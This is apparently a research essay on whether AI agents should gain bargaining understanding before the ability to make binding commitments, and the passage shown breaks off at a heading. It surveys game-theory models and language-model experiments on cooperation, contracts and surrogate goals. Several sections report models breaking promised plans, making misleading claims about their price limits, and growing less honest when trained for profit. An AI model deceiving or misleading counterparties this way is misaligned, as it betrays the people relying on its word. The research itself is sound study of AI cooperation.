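Suppose Bob has a 10% chance of committing, and Alice knows it. She is right to commit, since nine times out of ten she will get 60. The other time she gets nothing and wishes she had waited, but she would make the same choice again in the same position. So a clash doesn't prove that anyone reasoned badly. Agents who care little about losses from conflict, or who are very confident that others will give way, may take this risk knowingly.

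Alice could avoid the risk by finding out Bob's demand first, but then her own commitment could no longer influence it. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit before learning what the other will demand. This makes demands different from other things rivals don't know about each other, such as their military strength, where better evidence could help both sides if they disagree about who would win a war.

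### Rational bargainers who still clash

Economists have studied how much rationality protects bargainers who can bind themselves. In 1982, Vincent Crawford turned Schelling's ideas into a formal model in which two negotiators each announce a demand. If the demands are incompatible, each negotiator privately learns how much backing down would hurt them, then decides whether to do it. For example, a politician may not know how much backing down from a public promise would anger voters until after making it.

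Crawford found that rational negotiators can fail to agree. Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment*, reproduced this result in a simpler version, where backing down carries either no penalty or one larger than the whole prize. If each side has a 30% chance of facing the large penalty, there is an equilibrium (a set of strategies that nobody gains by abandoning alone) in which talks fail 9% of the time, when both sides face that penalty and neither backs down.

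Surprisingly, if the probability of a high cost of retreating is below one half, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement. A bold demand is fairly safe because a negotiator can usually retreat at no cost, and the other side may retreat first. Both negotiators know the size of the prize and the odds that retreating will be costly, so ignorance of each other's values does not cause the disagreement.

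In 2008 Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen studied commitments that hold or fail by chance, with odds that don't depend on the size of the demand. As Dutta recounts, both parties in their model demand everything. To see why, suppose a rival commits to demanding all 100 units at stake, and the commitment holds 80% of the time. An agent that makes no commitment gets nothing if the rival's holds and, say, 50 if it fails, for an average of 10. If the agent makes the same commitment with the same odds, it gets 100 when only its own holds (16% of the time) and 50 when both fail (4%), for an average of 18. So it commits too, and 64% of the time both commitments hold and the talks collapse.

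Each agent can predict the other's strategy perfectly and still prefer to make its demand, so this conflict doesn't depend on any mistake. But the reasoning relies on conflict being no worse than surrender, which means the model fits failed deals better than wars. If each agent lost 100 in a clash, the second agent would average −46 by making its demand too and would do better to stay out.

Dutta's own results are more encouraging. He considered negotiators who both learn, almost exactly, what it would cost each of them to back down after they have made incompatible demands. If those costs can take any value across a wide range, a bold demand becomes less likely to succeed, because a rival offered 10 will back down only if doing so costs less than 10, while a rival offered 40 will back down at any cost below 40. Disagreement disappears when both sides face the same cost, or when their costs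 are independent and high costs are likely enough.

Learning about costs doesn't help by itself, though. If the only possible costs are the two extremes, bargainers can still disagree even when everyone learns them. The result depends on whether asking for more makes the other side less likely to yield. Dutta's later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, finds that "familiar" bargainers agree immediately. But it models familiarity by requiring their agreements to survive renegotiation, which is a stronger assumption than knowing each other's values.

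### Seeing what the other side has done

If Bob could see Alice's commitment before choosing, he would accept 40 and avoid a clash. Alice's benefit may depend on how accurately he sees the commitment. Bagwell (1995) argued in *Commitment and observability in games* that even a slight error in what the second player sees eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Suppose Alice moves first, and Bob then receives a report of her choice that is right 99% of the time. If Bob is certain that Alice will wait, he will treat any report that she has committed as one of the rare errors and commit anyway. If Alice expects this, she does best to wait, which makes Bob's belief correct and leaves her with 40 even though she moved first.

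In another equilibrium, Bob is certain that Alice will commit and gives way regardless of the report. So in this game the first mover can still win when the report is slightly unreliable, but moving first no longer guarantees a win. Bagwell's example is worse for the first mover, because their favourite outcome could not be an equilibrium if both players chose at the same time.

Bagwell's claim holds only if players never randomise. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997) showed in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* that his game also has an equilibrium with some randomness. When errors in the report are rare, its outcome is close to what the leader would get if the follower could see the leader's move perfectly. In this equilibrium the leader usually commits but sometimes doesn't, so the follower has a reason to pay attention to the report.

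Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the two predictions on economics students, with 20 leaders and 20 followers in each version of the game. When reports were 99% accurate, 13 leaders made the committing move in the first round and 19 did in the fifth. When reports were 90% accurate, the number rose from 7 to 14. Noise seems to have discouraged leaders from committing at first, but with experience most of them committed, and most followers gave way. This counts against Bagwell's prediction, at least for people who can practise a simple game.

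Having to pay for information causes a similar problem. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader has a small cost, both players get the payoffs they would get if the follower couldn't observe the leader at all. If Bob is already sure what Alice has done, he won't pay to check, so her actual choice can't influence him. As in the experiment, committing regains its value when players are less than perfectly rational. Checking a rival's commitment may be both costly and unreliable for AI agents, so these results are a reason to doubt that moving first will always bring an advantage, though not a reason to expect agents to stop trying.

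#### Clearer demands mean less conflict

*Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) presents a model in which more accurate information reduces conflict. One party makes a claim, and the other sees only a rough signal of its size before accepting or rejecting it. For example, a factory might choose how much to pollute, and a regulator might use an imperfect measurement of the pollution to decide whether to shut it down.

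If the regulator never shut the factory down, the factory would pollute even more. So the regulator has to reject some claims, although both sides would prefer to avoid this. In the equilibrium with the least conflict, the regulator accepts the claim when the signal is below a cutoff. The factory claims the entire benefit but no more, so the regulator is indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

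Rejections become rarer as the signal gets more precise. In one of Wolitzky's examples, the parties agree only 38% of the time when the typical error is as large as the whole prize, and 70% of the time when the signal is more accurate. With perfect information, conflict disappears. Letting the claimant describe its claim doesn't help, because it would always say the claim was small.

This is good evidence that some knowledge prevents conflict, but only knowledge of what the other party has claimed, since both parties already know each other's preferences. The clearer signal also benefits only the claimant. The responder gets nothing on average either way, so it would have no reason to give up anything for a better signal.

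Lock-in makes small errors more serious. Wolitzky finds that when parties bargain repeatedly and one rejection leads to permanent conflict, they will almost certainly end up in conflict eventually. For example, with a 1% chance of rejection each month, they would have about a 70% chance of permanent conflict within ten years.

### Why an agent might refuse to look

Wolitzky finds that when two parties take turns making offers, each does better if the other sees its demands clearly and if it sees the other's demands less clearly. His example is a firm whose skilled lawyers write clear contracts and whose busy chief executive is known to give counteroffers little attention. Schelling had similarly argued that a rival's commitment cannot deter a negotiator who is known to be unreachable.

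In the commit-or-wait game, whether Alice gains or loses from learning Bob's choice can depend on whether he expects her to look. Suppose Bob has a 20% chance of committing, and Alice can secretly find out whether he has. If he has, she accepts 40, and otherwise she commits and gets 60. Her average rises from 48 to 56. Now suppose Bob knows in advance that she will look. He knows she will accept 40 if he commits, so he commits, and she gets 8 less than the 48 she averaged without looking.

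This problem is central to DiGiovanni's account of AI bargaining. In his server example, Bob has a reason not to look at Alice's program, because it may demand more if he does. Even if her program can't detect that he looked, Alice can watch the server herself and wait until he looks before committing to a high demand.

Bob could commit without looking and have his program lower its demand if the two programs would clash, but Alice can exploit this as she could any visible escape clause. Bob again has to weigh the risk of conflict against the risk of a worse deal. Suppose adapting would get him 30 for certain, while insisting on 50 would get him 50 if Alice's demand is compatible and 0 if it isn't. Insisting is better on average if he thinks the chance of compatibility is above 60%. If a clash would give him −100 instead of 0, he would need to be more than about 87% sure.

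According to DiGiovanni, whether refusing to look is rational depends on what each agent wants, how much risk it accepts and what it expects of the other. Some information, such as a rival's offer of an SPI, may also be safe to receive.

This creates a problem for developers who want agents to study their counterparts before committing. Rivals who know that an agent follows this rule also know it will look for their commitments, so they may demand more. An agent can reduce this danger by learning what rivals value and consider fair while refusing to let their latest demands influence it. But it may struggle to prove that those demands had no influence.

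### Whether to assume equilibrium

Most of these models use a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent's strategy is the best response to what the others actually do. The 4% figure in the commit-or-wait game comes from such an equilibrium. DiGiovanni thinks researchers shouldn't assume that AI agents will bargain this way.

His main reason is that agents may want to remain uncertain about each other until they have committed. Equilibrium is a sensible prediction only if agents learn a great deal about each other, and an agent that learned this much might end up in an equilibrium that was worse for it. He knows of no standard argument for expecting equilibrium that accounts for this incentive. A rival's strategy is also hard to guess because there are so many possible conditional commitments.

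One defence of equilibrium is that agents learn from experience. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that rational players who keep playing the same game will eventually play approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, provided their initial beliefs don't rule out what the others are doing. But this result requires repeated play, and an agent making an irreversible commitment may never reach a second round. DiGiovanni also doubts that a rival's record is a good guide to a new situation. In Huck and Müller's experiment, for example, the students' behaviour in the first round was a poor guide to their behaviour in the fifth.

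Another defence is that an agent can work out what a rational agent would do in its rival's position. The economist David Pearce objected in 1984 that this assumes there is only one rational choice. If several choices are reasonable, two rational players may each respond sensibly to a wrong guess about the other. In the commit-or-wait game, both committing and waiting can be reasonable.

Economists also have a version of equilibrium for players who don't know each other's private information, such as how much a rival values the prize. DiGiovanni considers this an improvement, but it still assumes that each player correctly predicts what the others would do given any private information they might have. He thinks AI agents may get these predictions wrong, so he would start from the beliefs they could plausibly hold and work out what each would choose given those beliefs.

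This approach seems better for judging how bad things could get, since it covers cases where both agents are overconfident. But if agents can hold any beliefs, almost any outcome is possible, as the commit-or-wait game shows, so researchers need evidence about which beliefs agents are likely to have. Equilibrium models remain useful for the narrower purpose of showing how negotiators can fail to agree even when their beliefs about each other's strategies are correct, as happens in Crawford's model. Correcting wrong beliefs about strategies would therefore not be enough to prevent such failures.

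### Knowing what others want and knowing what they have done

An agent can learn about rivals' values and ideas of fairness in training, before it meets a particular rival, so the case for understanding before committing is mainly about these. To learn what that rival has committed to, the agent needs a reliable way to check when they meet, and it may prefer not to check.

Knowing how much the other side values a deal seems to help. Wolitzky (2024), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information or Reputation*, cites studies of union contracts in which strikes seem to be more common and longer when the parties are more uncertain about each other's private information. An agent that knows what a deal is worth to its counterpart is less likely to demand something the counterpart would never accept.

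Shared ideas of fairness can help even more. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which pairs of people divided 12 euros. One person proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. In some versions, the responder could first make a binding commitment to reject anything below a certain amount, or both could commit at the same time. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing.

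A purely selfish responder should have committed to demanding 10 euros, leaving the proposer with 2. Most responders instead demanded about half. When both players could commit, proposers tended to demand half as well, so the two commitments were usually compatible. In the later rounds, players wasted almost no money in the versions with commitment, while pairs who couldn't commit still lost a significant amount to rejected offers. Players never met the same person twice, so they were learning how people in general behaved.

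Adding a third option to the commit-or-wait game, insisting on half, shows why this works. If some agents insist on half and the rest wait, demanding 60 succeeds only against those who wait, so it stops being worthwhile once more than one agent in six insists on half. An agent that understands this norm has a selfish reason to respect it. This is the best theoretical support for putting understanding first, because understanding changes what agents demand as well as how well they predict each other.

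This depends on the agents sharing a norm, however. Half of 12 euros is an obvious choice, but Alice and Bob have no equally obvious way to share their computing cluster. Even if each learns everything about the other's values and about both the Nash and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, Alice still gets more from one solution and Bob from the other. Each also knows that the other would rather give way than leave the cluster idle. They no longer mistake each other's demands for aggression, but each still has a reason to commit first.

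## What AI agents do when they bargain and can bind themselves

Researchers have run many experiments in which AI agents bargain, make promises or sign contracts. In most of them, language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play simple games for points. Several of the experiments test assumptions behind the rival views on whether understanding or commitment should come first, though nobody designed them to settle that question.

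### Whether better reasoning brings more cooperation

If understanding made agents cooperative, models that think for longer before answering should cooperate more. Two experiments from 2025 mostly found the opposite.

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a public goods game in groups of four. Each player either keeps its points or puts them into a pot, which the game doubles and shares equally. A player gets back half of what it puts in, so each player does best by keeping its points, but all four do better if everyone contributes than if no one does. When GPT-4o answered straight away, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When they made it reason through 15 steps first, it contributed in 33%.

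They also compared ordinary models with "reasoning" versions, which work through a problem before they answer. In 100 trials of the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4o cooperated 95 times and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 only 16 times. With reasoning, cooperation by Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96 trials to 3, but cooperation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell only from 100 to 96. DeepSeek-V3 cooperated only 3 times even without reasoning. When groups played the public goods game for ten rounds, four copies of GPT-4o earned an average of 3,932 points and four copies of o1 earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it benefited from GPT-4o's contributions while contributing less itself.

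In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of a model play a similar game for 15 rounds. Each copy received 20 tokens a round and could join a group whose members reward and punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, while o1-mini, a reasoning model, contributed 5.4. When the researchers raised the reasoning effort of o3-mini, another reasoning model, from low to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, but its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0. Each copy would have received 40 if they had all contributed nothing and left each other alone. Only punishment destroys tokens in this game, so at high effort it must have destroyed more tokens than the copies gained by contributing.

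By 2026, reasoning no longer made much difference to whether models cooperated. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a public goods game. The newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, still cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers speculate that developers now train all their models partly on text that reasoning models have written.

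Tewolde and colleagues told each model to maximise its own points, so some of this selfishness may come from following that instruction. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave their models no goal and still found a lot of free-riding.

This counts against the hope that agents will become cooperative just by becoming smarter. It isn't strong evidence against putting understanding first, because the case for doing so is mainly about bargaining problems.

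### What contracts change

Tewolde and colleagues then gave the same models several ways to sustain cooperation. In the contract version, each agent proposed payments between players that depended on the players' actions. The agents voted on the proposals and decided whether to accept the winning one. In the mediator version, agents could hand their decision to a mediator with a public plan, such as cooperating if everyone delegated and defecting otherwise. Handing over the decision is close to the unilateral conditional commitment that Dafoe and colleagues consider powerful but hard to construct.

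The table shows average scores from more than 50,000 decisions, where 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. The last column shows the averages after a simulation in which higher-scoring models became more common.

| What the agents could use | Average score | After simulated selection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Partners' records, including their former partners' records | 0.23 | Not calculated |
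| Partners' own recent records | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Agents that had nearly always defected gained most of the benefits of cooperation once they could make contracts. They didn't have to care about each other or understand each other any better. This is good evidence that fixing some failures to cooperate requires commitment rather than better understanding.

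The agents needed some skill to use contracts well. The researchers also tested them on the stag hunt, a game in which both players do best by cooperating as long as each expects the other to. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B failed to solve it with contracts, though every other mechanism worked. The researchers suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models.

Contracts also benefited some models much more than others. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14 on average, more than it would have got if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56, and the researchers describe it as sometimes "overly nice". Every contract needed consent, but an agent that bargained badly could still agree to give up part of its gains.

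Giving agents longer records of their partners' past didn't help and may have hurt, although the difference is within the margin of error. Tewolde suggests in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that the extra information becomes clutter. He also describes follow-up tests that bear on whether capable agents can rely on each other to decide alike. Agents cooperated more when told that their partner made similar decisions, but a random similarity score had nearly the same effect as one from a meaningful test. Agents also tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models.

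### How well models bargain

Language models show some odd weaknesses when they have to settle who gets how much.

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had models buy and sell cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. In each of up to six rounds, the buyer and seller simultaneously named prices and sent messages. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. The researchers ran 320 trials with each of five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and varied whether each side knew the other's price limit.

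Suppose the seller would accept as little as $1.50 and the buyer would pay up to $2.50. A seller who knows both limits should be able to get more than $2.00 from a buyer who knows only their own. But when Claude Sonnet 4.6 played both sides, the informed seller got only 29% of the gain from the trade, which in this example means a price of about $1.80. In all five models, the uninformed side got more of the gain, between 58% and 70%. When both sides knew both limits, they split it nearly equally.

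Uninformed agents tended to open with an ambitious price, and informed agents moved towards it. Informed agents also made misleading claims about their own limits, but this didn't get them better deals. They knew what the other side valued, which is one part of bargaining wisdom, but lacked the judgement to use it. Kokotajlo had argued that ignorance can help an agent that commits first, but here it helped even though no agent could commit.

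Training made the agents better negotiators and less honest. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyers and sellers together and rewarded them for profit, the agents became aggressive instead of learning to split the gain equally. Sellers came out ahead, and the two sides together gained less than untrained agents had. Every completed deal in this game produces the same total gain, so more negotiations must have ended without a deal. This supports the worry that agents practising with low stakes will learn to be bold. Developers who want wise bargainers will probably have to reward something other than profit.

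Models can also misjudge their outside options. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports how twelve models responded to a fixed set of offers when the payoff for refusing changed. Only one set its minimum acceptable offer at the level that payoff implied. Another accepted every offer, including 10 points in each of 540 games where refusing would have guaranteed it 40. A third began to refuse low offers only when the payoffs changed, and its minimum then matched the typical human one instead of the one the payoffs implied, possibly because it was repeating what it had read about people.

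A model can have all the facts and still miss a deal that would benefit everyone. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had copies of Qwen3-Next-80B represent three groups. One representative proposed one of four plans, which took effect only if all three voted for it. Two of the plans would have benefited all three groups, but the representatives agreed on one of these in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali also showed the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan, they agreed on one in 31 of 60.

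The proposer could already have worked out these counts from the payoffs it had, so a small aid to understanding made a large difference. But the help only raised the model to the level of chance, since a proposer choosing at random would have picked a good plan about half the time.

The right to refuse worked much better. Across both versions, all three representatives approved each of the 37 plans that helped everyone. The other 83 plans would have lost one group points, and that group's representative voted against every one. In an earlier study with GPT-4.1, 15 of 24 offers passed under majority rule, and all 15 left one group worse off. When every group had to agree, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. Requiring consent protected the groups from bad deals but didn't help them find good ones.

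### Promises and contracts

Language models often break promises that nothing enforces. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often GPT, Claude and Llama models broke their announced plans in ten-round games. Llama broke its plan 98% of the time in the diner's dilemma, where players split a restaurant bill, but only 10% of the time in a game about a shared resource. In a public goods game, GPT's rate fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the tenth. A counterpart who saw a model keep to its plan in one game would have learned little about whether it would do so in another.

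Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, tested whether enforcement helps when agents negotiate their own terms. Two copies of a model cross a board of red and blue squares, spending a chip of the matching colour on each move. One player has only red chips for these squares and the other only blue, so they often need each other's help. A player gets 20 points for reaching the far corner and 5 for each chip left over. The players can promise to spend chips on some of each other's moves, but they don't have to keep the promise.

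The researchers tested six models on 80 boards, usually once per board for each type of contract. Without contracts, players failed to keep 32% of their promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Qwen3-30B.

In one version with contracts, the players agree in advance which squares they will pay for, another model turns the agreement into structured data, and the game enforces it automatically. In a second version, the players' conversation serves as the contract, and a judge model decides at every move whether it applies. On boards where each player needed the other, both reached the corner 61% of the time without a contract, 79% with the automatic contract, and 46% with the conversational one.

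The two kinds of contract covered similar numbers of squares, about 1.3 per player, but each player needed help with two, so players had to keep making deals after signing in order to finish. Those with conversational contracts proposed about half as many further deals, and when they turned one down, they cited the contract as a reason 94% of the time. They had bound themselves to an incomplete agreement and then relied on it too much. People who want understanding to come first worry about this kind of mistake, and even this mild form of it left agents worse off than if they had signed nothing.

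The type of contract also affected who gained. On some boards, one player could finish alone while the other needed help. Automatic contracts about squares raised the weaker player's average score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. When players negotiated over points, only one was due any payment on 39% of these boards. Stronger players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers came out 7.4 points ahead on average. Wyse and colleagues got very different results by giving the same models different contracts, which supports the view that the kind of commitment matters.

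Agents might also commit by showing each other their code. According to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), language models that can read each other's programs have behaved both cooperatively and deceptively.

### Learning to commit by doing it

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained learning programs simpler than language models that could make commitments from the start. At each step, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals and decides whether to commit. If all of them commit, they carry out their proposals; otherwise, they all act freely.

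In a Prisoner's Dilemma, letting agents commit to joint proposals makes mutual cooperation stable, but mutual defection is stable too, and agents may never discover the better outcome. The researchers therefore added a training penalty for joint proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting freely. Their agents earned more than agents trained without commitments, with a mediator, or with contracts that transfer rewards.

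This is the best experimental support for letting agents learn by making commitments. But each commitment lasted for one step and needed everyone's consent, so a mistake did little damage and nobody could gain by committing first. The penalty also depends on estimates of what each agent would gain from a proposal, so in effect Zhu and colleagues gave the agents some understanding of each other's interests along with the ability to commit.

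### Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) used 101 scenarios, each with two versions of a threat, to test whether a language model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner pay for a listing in its directory. The company threatens to spread rumours about the restaurant in one version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in the other.

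Instructing the model to treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats worked poorly. A method with three prompts worked much better. In the first, the model checks whether the scenario contains a threat to burn money. In the second, it rewrites that threat as an ordinary one, and in the third, it responds to the rewritten scenario. The third prompt doesn't include the original threat. If it did, the model might refuse more often, because the prompt would show that nothing bad would happen to the owner.

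Training GPT-3.5 to respond as intended worked about as well on threats as the three-prompt method, but had more side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, the trained model's choices shifted by about 9 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 for that method.

In early tests, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas, as readily as to real ones, so the researchers added instructions to stop this. An agent can therefore adopt a surrogate goal while it is still a poor bargainer, if competent people set it up. No agent played the threatener, so the experiment did not test whether a rival would believe in the surrogate goal and change its threats.

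The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models would rule out SPIs by mistake. Some tests will check whether a model endorses commitments that would make SPIs impossible, including when a user asks for such commitments. Others will check whether the model can recognise an SPI, whether it is overconfident about questions that experts dispute, and whether it looks for SPIs before a high-stakes decision when it has time. The tests will start with conversations and move on to negotiations in which agents delegate to subagents.

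The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* mentions a brief report on its first tests of this kind. In the research agenda, DiGiovanni describes current models as "mostly poor at conceptual reasoning about SPIs", even when given a lot of background material, but calls this evidence anecdotal. He also thinks models may make clear mistakes on only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts, and is unsure how well findings about current models will apply to future ones.

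### How far the results apply to newer models

The newest models named in these experiments are Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but several experiments used much older ones. The researchers who studied surrogate goals trained GPT-3.5 in April 2024. Much stronger models are available in late 2026, and findings can become outdated quickly, as the link between reasoning and selfishness shows.

Plain mistakes seem most likely to disappear. A stronger model will probably rank 40 points above 10, or detect that a contract covers too few squares. But bargaining may improve unevenly. In the buyer-seller experiment, an uninformed buyer gained less from GPT-5.5 than from Claude Sonnet 4.6, while an uninformed seller gained almost as much.

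It is harder to predict how cooperative newer models will be. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) argues that models from different developers are becoming similar in competitive skill but not in their willingness to cooperate. If so, a result for one company's model may not apply to another's, even if both are equally capable. The newest models in that study played only once under each set of conditions, so its estimates for individual models are rough.

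Results that follow from the rules of a game should last longer, because even a selfish agent has reason to cooperate when a contract makes cooperation in its interest. In the *CoopEval* simulation, contracts worked even better after the less successful models had disappeared.

### An experiment on the order

None of these experiments varies the order in which agents gain the two abilities:

| Experiment | Differences in understanding | Differences in ability to commit |
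| --- | --- | --- |
| Li and Shirado | Amount of reasoning | None |
| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | Type of model and reasoning effort | None |
| Tewolde and colleagues | Only through the choice of models | Nothing, a mediator or contracts |
| Miceli-Barone and colleagues | Knowledge of the other side's limit, and training | None |
| Ali | Whether the proposer sees how many groups gain | None in the main experiment |
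| Wyse and colleagues | Only through the choice of models | No contract or one of several types |
| Zhu and colleagues | Agents learn during training | With or without commitments |
| Oesterheld and colleagues | None by design | Different ways to install a surrogate goal |

None of them lets an agent bind itself to a demand or threat without the other side's consent, either, so they don't test the commitment race. In March 2026, *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* also noted a lack of tests in which several parties negotiate step by step and make binding commitments.

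A direct test could have pairs of agents play 20 rounds. In each round, they would divide the gains from a joint project, and one of them would have to pay its costs before the other paid anything. As with the computing cluster, the agents could defend two different splits as fair. Either agent could bind itself to a demand without the other's consent, and the other would learn of this only after a delay.

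One group of agents would study bargaining before the first round but would be unable to commit until round 11. A second group would be able to commit from the first round but would not study bargaining until just before round 11. From then on, both groups would have the same abilities and the same training. If the agents that could commit early still did worse, the order would have done lasting harm. The first ten rounds would show what the first group lost by waiting to commit, since its agents could not make reliable promises about the costs.

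The researchers could run one version where commitments last until the end and another where they expire after each round. If committing early did lasting harm only in the first version, lock-in would be the likely cause. If it did lasting harm in both, the agents would probably have learned bad habits. Pairing agents from different groups would show what happens to a developer who waits while others don't. Other versions could replace binding demands with contracts or SPIs, to test whether the kind of commitment matters more than the order.

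The researchers would need to check whether the agents had learned from the lessons. Before round 11, they could ask each agent to predict what its counterpart would accept, and compare its predictions with those of agents that had read an unrelated text of the same length. They could also assign some early commitments at random, as *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) assigned public promises to models instead of letting them choose. That would separate the effect of having a commitment from the effect of being an agent that would choose one.

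Lessons in a prompt also only roughly approximate how models gain understanding in practice. A developer can connect an agent to a contract system in an afternoon, but a model gets most of its understanding of other people from months of training. A better version of the experiment would train the agents between rounds, but it would cost much more.

If 10% of pairs clashed under one order and 20% under the other, about 200 pairs in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. When clashes are very damaging, they may be much rarer, as in the commit-or-wait game. The researchers would need nearly 6,000 pairs in each group to tell a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8%.

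## Who controls the order, and what developers could do

Developers have already given AI agents some ability to make binding commitments, without waiting for them to become good bargainers. As of late 2026, agents can spend money, sign in to websites and negotiate with suppliers. Stronger abilities, such as proving to a rival that they will never back down, mostly don't exist yet, so developers could still make agents wise bargainers before adding those. But it isn't clear that anyone can choose the order.

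### What agents can already commit to

The best-known agents still ask before they do anything important. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse as assistants that can complete tasks without waiting for a request. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user bought is now $300 cheaper, but starts a refund request only "once you approve". Users also have to approve purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

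Other agents pay without asking. A developer puts digital dollars into an agent's wallet, and the agent pays for what it needs as it works, including computing power, live data and help from more capable AI models (Grigera Naón, 2026, *AI agents are on a shopping spree*). Many agents pay through x402, a protocol for automatic online payments. On Base, a blockchain (a shared public ledger) that grew out of the company Coinbase, bots had made about 1,500 x402 payments by mid-2025 and more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% were for less than 10 cents.

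Some agents handle larger sums. *AI agents are shopping like never before* (Roberts, 2026) describes a Mastercard demonstration in which the owner of a snack business gives an agent $400 to create and run an advertising campaign. Walmart uses an automated platform to negotiate with suppliers too numerous for its human negotiators to deal with one by one, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that agents have begun to negotiate legal contracts with each other, and that new technologies such as the Agent2Agent protocol could make such negotiations common.

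Most of this has little to do with commitment in bargaining. An agent that pays 10 cents for some data can't get the money back, but the deal is over at once and doesn't change what anyone else will do next. The same tools could be used to make bargaining commitments, though. EconoTimes' *AI Agents Gain Wallet Access on Base* (2026) reported in November that Base had added a way for agents to receive, transfer and spend money. Base also runs smart contracts, so an agent could deposit $1,000 in one and forfeit the deposit if it later pays more than a price it has announced. That would work like Schelling's bet on the house, and a seller could check it on the public ledger.

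These payment systems bind buyers better than they bind sellers. A study described in EconoTimes' *AWS Adds Agent Spending Caps* (2026) counted 136.7 million payments on Base worth $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each, but found that the totals are weak evidence of whether buyers got the services they paid for. An agent can make an irreversible payment and receive nothing. Making sellers' promises to deliver reliable would help more than adding another way to pay.

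Agents also have no good way to check how another agent would behave in a situation that hasn't happened yet. The renegotiation programs behind some safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) require this check, and a payment record doesn't contain the information needed for it. For example, an agent can stake $1,000 on a position, but it can't prove that it would give up $10,000 to defend it.

### Whether anyone can choose the order

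A model's developer only partly controls this order. The developer trains the model, but a customer can connect it to another company's wallet or contract system. Roberts notes that x402 is open source, so anyone can use it or build on it. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) predicts that no single protocol will win. If so, no single company could decide what agents may commit to. Developers also lack precise control over how wisely models bargain, since models get much of their understanding of people from general training.

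Groups that set shared standards may have more influence. The foundation behind x402 launched in July 2026 with 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard, Stripe and Google. Meta, Walmart, Shopify and several other companies are developing a standard for how personal agents deal with businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). These groups could build spending caps and time limits into their standards, but their main concern seems to be getting agents to work together. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are cooperating on protocols because they think agents must be able to communicate.

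#### When only one developer holds back

Suppose Alice and Bob are AI agents working for two companies, and they have to share 100 hours a week on a computing cluster, with the same payoffs as before. Bob's developer doesn't let him make binding commitments, but Alice's developer has no such rule, so she can bind herself to demand 95 hours. Bob then has to choose between nothing and 5 hours, which are worth 6.25 points to him. He would have got 50 points from the Nash solution and 35.7 from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.

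If Alice's developer is the one who holds back, she loses much less, because Bob has no use for more than 40 hours and will leave her the other 60. So how much an agent loses when its developer holds back depends on how much its unrestrained rival wants. Bob's company also has some protection, because it could rent capacity elsewhere or refuse to work with Alice's company again. Alice has to consider this before she demands 95 hours.

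Developers could try to hold back together. One might promise to withhold strong commitment devices as long as its main competitors do the same, which would itself be a conditional commitment. Competitors could examine each other's products, but would find it much harder to check agents that a company uses only for its own negotiations. A developer that expected the agreement to collapse would have a reason to have its agents commit first, so a weak agreement might start the race to commit that it was meant to prevent.

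#### Verification supports threats as well as promises

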